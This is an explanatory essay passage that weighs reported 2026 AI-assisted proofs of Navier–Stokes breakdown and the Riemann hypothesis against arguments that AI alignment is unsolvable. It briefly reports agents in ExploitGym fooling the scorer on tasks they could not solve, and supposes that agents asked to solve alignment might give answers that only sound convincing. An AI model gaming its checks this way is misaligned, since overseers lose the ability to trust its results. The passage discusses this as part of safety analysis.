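In the autumn of 2026, AI found or helped find proofs that settled two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on 8 September that they can, because the fluid's speed can become infinite even when the outside force on it is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI, proved that the equations can break down without any outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was also settled that month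 by a proof made with AI.

These results weaken a common argument that alignment must be unsolvable because nobody can see how to solve it. For 167 years nobody could see how to prove the Riemann hypothesis either. But mathematicians had good reason to think it was true, because they had checked the first ten trillion cases without finding an exception. There is no comparable evidence that alignment has a solution, and nobody has stated the alignment problem as exactly as the Riemann hypothesis.

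AI can't do what has been proved impossible. It won't write a program that solves the halting problem, or a risk score that avoids the limits set by the fairness theorems without changing one of their assumptions. AI may also prove that other things are impossible. The Navier–Stokes proof went against those who hoped to show that fluids always flow smoothly, and a future proof might show that some exact version of alignment can't be achieved.

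The mathematical successes also came under conditions that Yudkowsky says alignment lacks. A faulty proof harms nobody and a proof checker can reject it, so 10,000 agents can keep failing until one succeeds. In ExploitGym, where the check was weaker, many agents had tasks they could not solve and put their efforts into fooling the scorer. Agents asked to solve alignment might do the same if people judged their answers by how convincing they sounded.

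AI could help most with the parts of alignment that people can check. It might prove that an agent with certain goals always accepts shutdown, or that a program never exceeds its permissions. It could also run thousands of experiments on weaker models. That would make Yudkowsky's deadline less of a problem, although the same abilities may bring dangerous systems sooner. It is much harder to check in advance whether a training method will keep a superintelligence safe. A proof would need an accurate model of the system and the world, and the most direct test is to build the superintelligence and run it, which is the first critical try.
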